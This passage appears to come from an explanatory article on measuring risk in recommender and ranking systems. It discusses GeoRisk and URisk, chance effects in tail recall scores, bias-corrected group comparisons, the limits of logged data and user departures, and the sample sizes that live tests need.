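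Rodrigues (2025), in *Risk-sensitive optimization of neural deep learning ranking models*, reports that RiskLoss raised GeoRisk for the top ten recommendations by up to 4.5%, without a significant loss of average quality. That figure alone would not show that risk fell. Because of the square root, a 9% rise in average score would raise GeoRisk by about 4.5% even if ZRisk stayed the same. A more direct result is that users who are hard to serve received over 11% fewer bad recommendations. (VRisk, which covers the interests within one list, can also be calculated relative to a baseline.)

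### Chance in tail scores

Offline tests hide some of each user's liked items and measure recall, the share of those items that the recommender finds. Suppose every user has five hidden items and the recommender finds each with probability 0.5. It serves everyone equally well, but by chance it will find none of the items for 3% of users, one for 16% and two for 31%. The 30% of users with the lowest recall will therefore average about 0.25, and the 30% with the highest will average about 0.75.

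Holding out more items per user helps with this problem. The tail score would be 0.37 with 20 items and 0.44 with 100. Testing more users would only reduce the margin of error, and with a million users the tail score would still be 0.25.

Comparisons with a baseline have the same weakness. Suppose an old and a new recommender each find any held-out item with probability 0.5, independently of each other. With five held-out items per user, about 38% of users will appear to be worse off with the new one, even though the two are equally accurate. The film experiment by Ekstrand and colleagues also had only five held-out ratings per user, so noise may account for some of the 30% who seemed worse off with the new model.

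URisk turns this noise into apparent risk because it gives chance losses more weight than chance gains. In the example with two equally good recommenders, the expected URisk at α = 1 is −0.12. With 100 users, TRisk would be about −2.5, which is statistically significant even though there is no real risk. The test accounts for random variation in which users were selected, but not for the bias from having so few items per user. The effect is smaller if the two recommenders tend to find the same items.

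Very low percentiles can be uninformative for a similar reason. In the film experiment, the score at the 10th percentile was zero for the old recommender, the new one and a simple list of popular films. Ekstrand and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals by *bootstrapping*, or repeatedly drawing samples of users from the original ones. The interval for the 10th percentile ran from 0.000 to 0.000, mostly because five held-out films are too few to tell poor service from very poor service, so its narrowness is not a sign of certainty. The medians were more useful, at 0.012 for the old recommender and 0.021 for the new one.

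If users have short histories, researchers can repeat the experiment with different held-out items and average each user's scores before working out who is in the tail. This requires retraining the model for each split, and someone who has rated ten films cannot supply 100 different test items.

Another remedy is to define the tail before looking at the test scores. Researchers can define it by a fixed characteristic, such as a short history, or use one set of held-out items to identify the worst-served users and another to measure their recall. But they have to test both recommenders on the second set. If they compare the old recommender's score on the first set with the new one's score on the second, recall in the example will rise from 0.25 to 0.5 even if the two recommenders are identical.

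Comparisons between fixed groups can still mislead if some groups are small. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures of differences between groups overstate them, because they count sampling noise as real variation. The paper gives an estimator that removes this bias. On a real dataset, the differences were significant with the usual estimators but not with the corrected one. The same idea applies to the users with five items each. The variance of their recall is 0.5 × 0.5/5 = 0.05, which is what chance alone would produce, so the corrected variance is zero.

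Someone who tests enough groups will find one that improved by chance. Ekstrand and colleagues warn against searching for such groups and recommend reporting the whole distribution of results instead of a few chosen examples.

### What past data cannot show

Even a precise offline score reflects only the reactions recorded in the logs. Tests usually count an item the user never saw as irrelevant, so a recommender that replaces a divisive film with a safer, unfamiliar one gets no credit even if the user would have enjoyed it. Reweighting the logs helps only with items that the old system sometimes showed.

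The scores also depend on assumptions about how users behave. The main measure in the film experiment gives each position in the list 80% of the weight of the one above it, which assumes that users are fairly patient. If that figure is below about 72%, the old recommender does better than the new one.

A change in score may not match what people notice. Benham and colleagues cite a study in which only one score, whether the first result was relevant, reliably predicted how well people completed a search task. They therefore tried a version of the risk measures that gives small changes very little weight. When losses count double, a drop of 0.24 normally counts as 0.48. In their version it counts as about 0.08, while a drop from 1 to 0 still counts as about 2. The eight leading entries from 2012 kept the same GeoRisk order under this version. The test used one collection of queries and one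 quality measure, and nobody asked users which drops had bothered them.

Logs are especially misleading about people who leave. Benham and colleagues note that users may abandon a search service whose quality varies, even if its average quality is higher than its competitors'. Suppose X's two unhappy users leave. Among the eight who remain, average satisfaction rises from 0.66 to 0.8, and the average for the worst fifth rises from 0.1 to 0.8. Risk would seem to have almost disappeared from the platform's data, even though the platform had driven away everyone it served badly. An evaluation can avoid this error by tracking everyone who used the service at the start and counting departures as bad outcomes.

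### Live tests

Ekstrand and colleagues treat an offline experiment as a way to decide whether a live test is worthwhile. Of the risk-aware recommenders described so far, only Bouneffouf's was tested live, and the tests measured clicks and reading, not whether users became annoyed or left.

A test of whether risk fell would also need to report results by situation. Bouneffouf sorted the situations in the diary study into five levels of risk and found that women had fewer high-risk situations than men and that users aged 20 to 35 had few. An average over all users could therefore hide a failure in the situations the algorithm was meant to handle, especially if the test groups differed in age or sex.

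Serious outcomes are often rare, so such a test needs many users. If 5% of users normally leave during the test period, a test with two groups needs about 28,000 users in each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference when departures fall to 4.5%. With about 1,000 users per group, R-UCB's live test would have had the same chance only if one algorithm had cut departures from 5% to about 2.6%.

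A live test also cannot usually produce a URisk score, because each user gets only one recommender. Suppose that in both groups 80% of users have a satisfaction of 0.8 and the rest have 0.1. The new recommender may have changed nothing, or it may have lowered a fifth of users from 0.8 to 0.1 and raised another fifth from 0.1 to 0.8. URisk at α = 1 would be 0 in the first case and −0.14 in the second, but the test results would look the same. To tell the two cases apart, a platform could record each user's satisfaction before the test and check whether previously satisfied users became unhappy more often with the new recommender than with the old one.
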